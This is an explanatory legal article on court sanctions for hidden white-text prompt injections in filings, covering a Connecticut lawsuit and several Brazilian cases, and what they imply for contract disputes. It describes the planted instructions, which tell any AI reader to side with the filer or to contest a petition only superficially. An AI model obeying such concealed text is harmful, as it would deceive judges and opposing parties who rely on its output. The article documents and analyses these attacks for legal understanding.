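*The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (Harris Beach Murtha, 2026) describes a lawsuit that Matthew Elliott, representing himself, brought against New York Bariatric Group in the Connecticut Superior Court. After the court denied his motion for a default judgment, Elliott filed another on 24 July 2026. It contained tiny white text telling any AI model that read the document to agree with it and treat the earlier denial as an error. Judge Spader noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the filings on paper.

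The judge issued a formal warning about concealed text on 31 July and called a hearing for 4 August. Elliott kept hiding text in his filings, although the later messages were jokes and not instructions to a model. He told the court that he had been auditing whether it used AI to decide motions, but the judge did not believe him.

In his decision of 6 August, quoted at length in Berman (2026), *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, Judge Spader compared the plaintiff's hidden text to an ex parte communication, meaning private contact with the court that the other side can't see or answer. The instruction had no effect because the court does not use AI to review filings, but the judge held that "the wrong lies in the attempt". Connecticut's new rule on AI did not cover hidden instructions, so he relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent power to protect its proceedings.

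Elliott's lawsuit can continue, but he lost the right to file electronically and must now file on paper. The judge called this restriction the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct.

Judge Spader also wrote that Elliott could have addressed AI systems in plain, visible words, and that hiding the instruction was evidence of a malicious purpose. This reasoning would help a customer whose supplier used white text, but it would help much less against an ordinary visible clause, which the customer can read and respond to.

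### The Brazilian decisions

Judge Spader found no American precedent and looked to Brazil, where a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, had fined two lawyers on 12 May 2026. Their petition on behalf of a worker contained instructions in white text for AI systems to contest it only superficially and not to challenge its documents. Sagin reports that the fine was 10% of the claim's value, or about R$84,250, payable jointly. Bush and Gray put it at roughly $16,500.

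Accounts differ on how the text was found. Bush and Gray write that Galileu, an AI tool that helps Brazil's labour judges draft decisions, detected and blocked it. Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the Mato Grosso bar, writes that the judge found it by changing the colour of the text after noticing irregularities in the document.

The court held that the offence was complete when the lawyers filed the document, whether or not any AI system followed its instructions. The defendant had not appeared in the case, so no defence had been weakened. Brazilian law normally leaves the discipline of lawyers to the bar, but the court decided that this protection did not extend to sabotage. It fined the lawyers but not the worker they represented, because lawyers are responsible for drafting and the worker had no control over the text.

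The wording of the instruction suggests that the lawyers were targeting the other side as well as the court, since a defendant's lawyer, not a judge, contests a petition. That lawyer might use AI to draft the response, which makes the case more like a contract negotiation in which one party tries to mislead the other's assistant.

Other Brazilian authorities have since punished similar conduct. PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports that in June an appeal judge in the state of Paraíba refused to suspend fines totalling R$32,800. PB Agora's *Mantida suspensão de advogados que usaram prompt oculto de IA na PB* (2026) reports that on 30 July the state's bar council upheld the interim suspension of two lawyers. Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that in October a Supreme Court justice, Alexandre de Moraes, fined a lawyer R$5,000 for prompt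 injection.

### Why these cases don't settle the contract question

The Connecticut and Parauapebas courts were protecting their own proceedings. A supplier that emails a draft contract to a customer files nothing in court and owes the court no duty of candour. Neither decision binds a court hearing a contract dispute, though a judge might cite either one as evidence that hiding instructions is dishonest.

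Both courts also punished the attempt alone. Neither compensated a victim, and the Brazilian fine went to the federal government. An attempt may be enough for a fine, but a customer who wants to cancel a contract for misrepresentation has to prove that the deception led it to sign, and one who wants damages has to prove a loss. Neither court had to consider whether someone who relies on an AI summary is relying on the document's author.

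A customer can reduce the uncertainty by asking the supplier to warrant that the draft contains no text meant to influence automated review. If the supplier breaks that promise, the customer can claim for breach of contract without showing that an instruction to a model counts as a false statement. The customer would still have to prove its loss, and a dishonest supplier may sign the warranty anyway.
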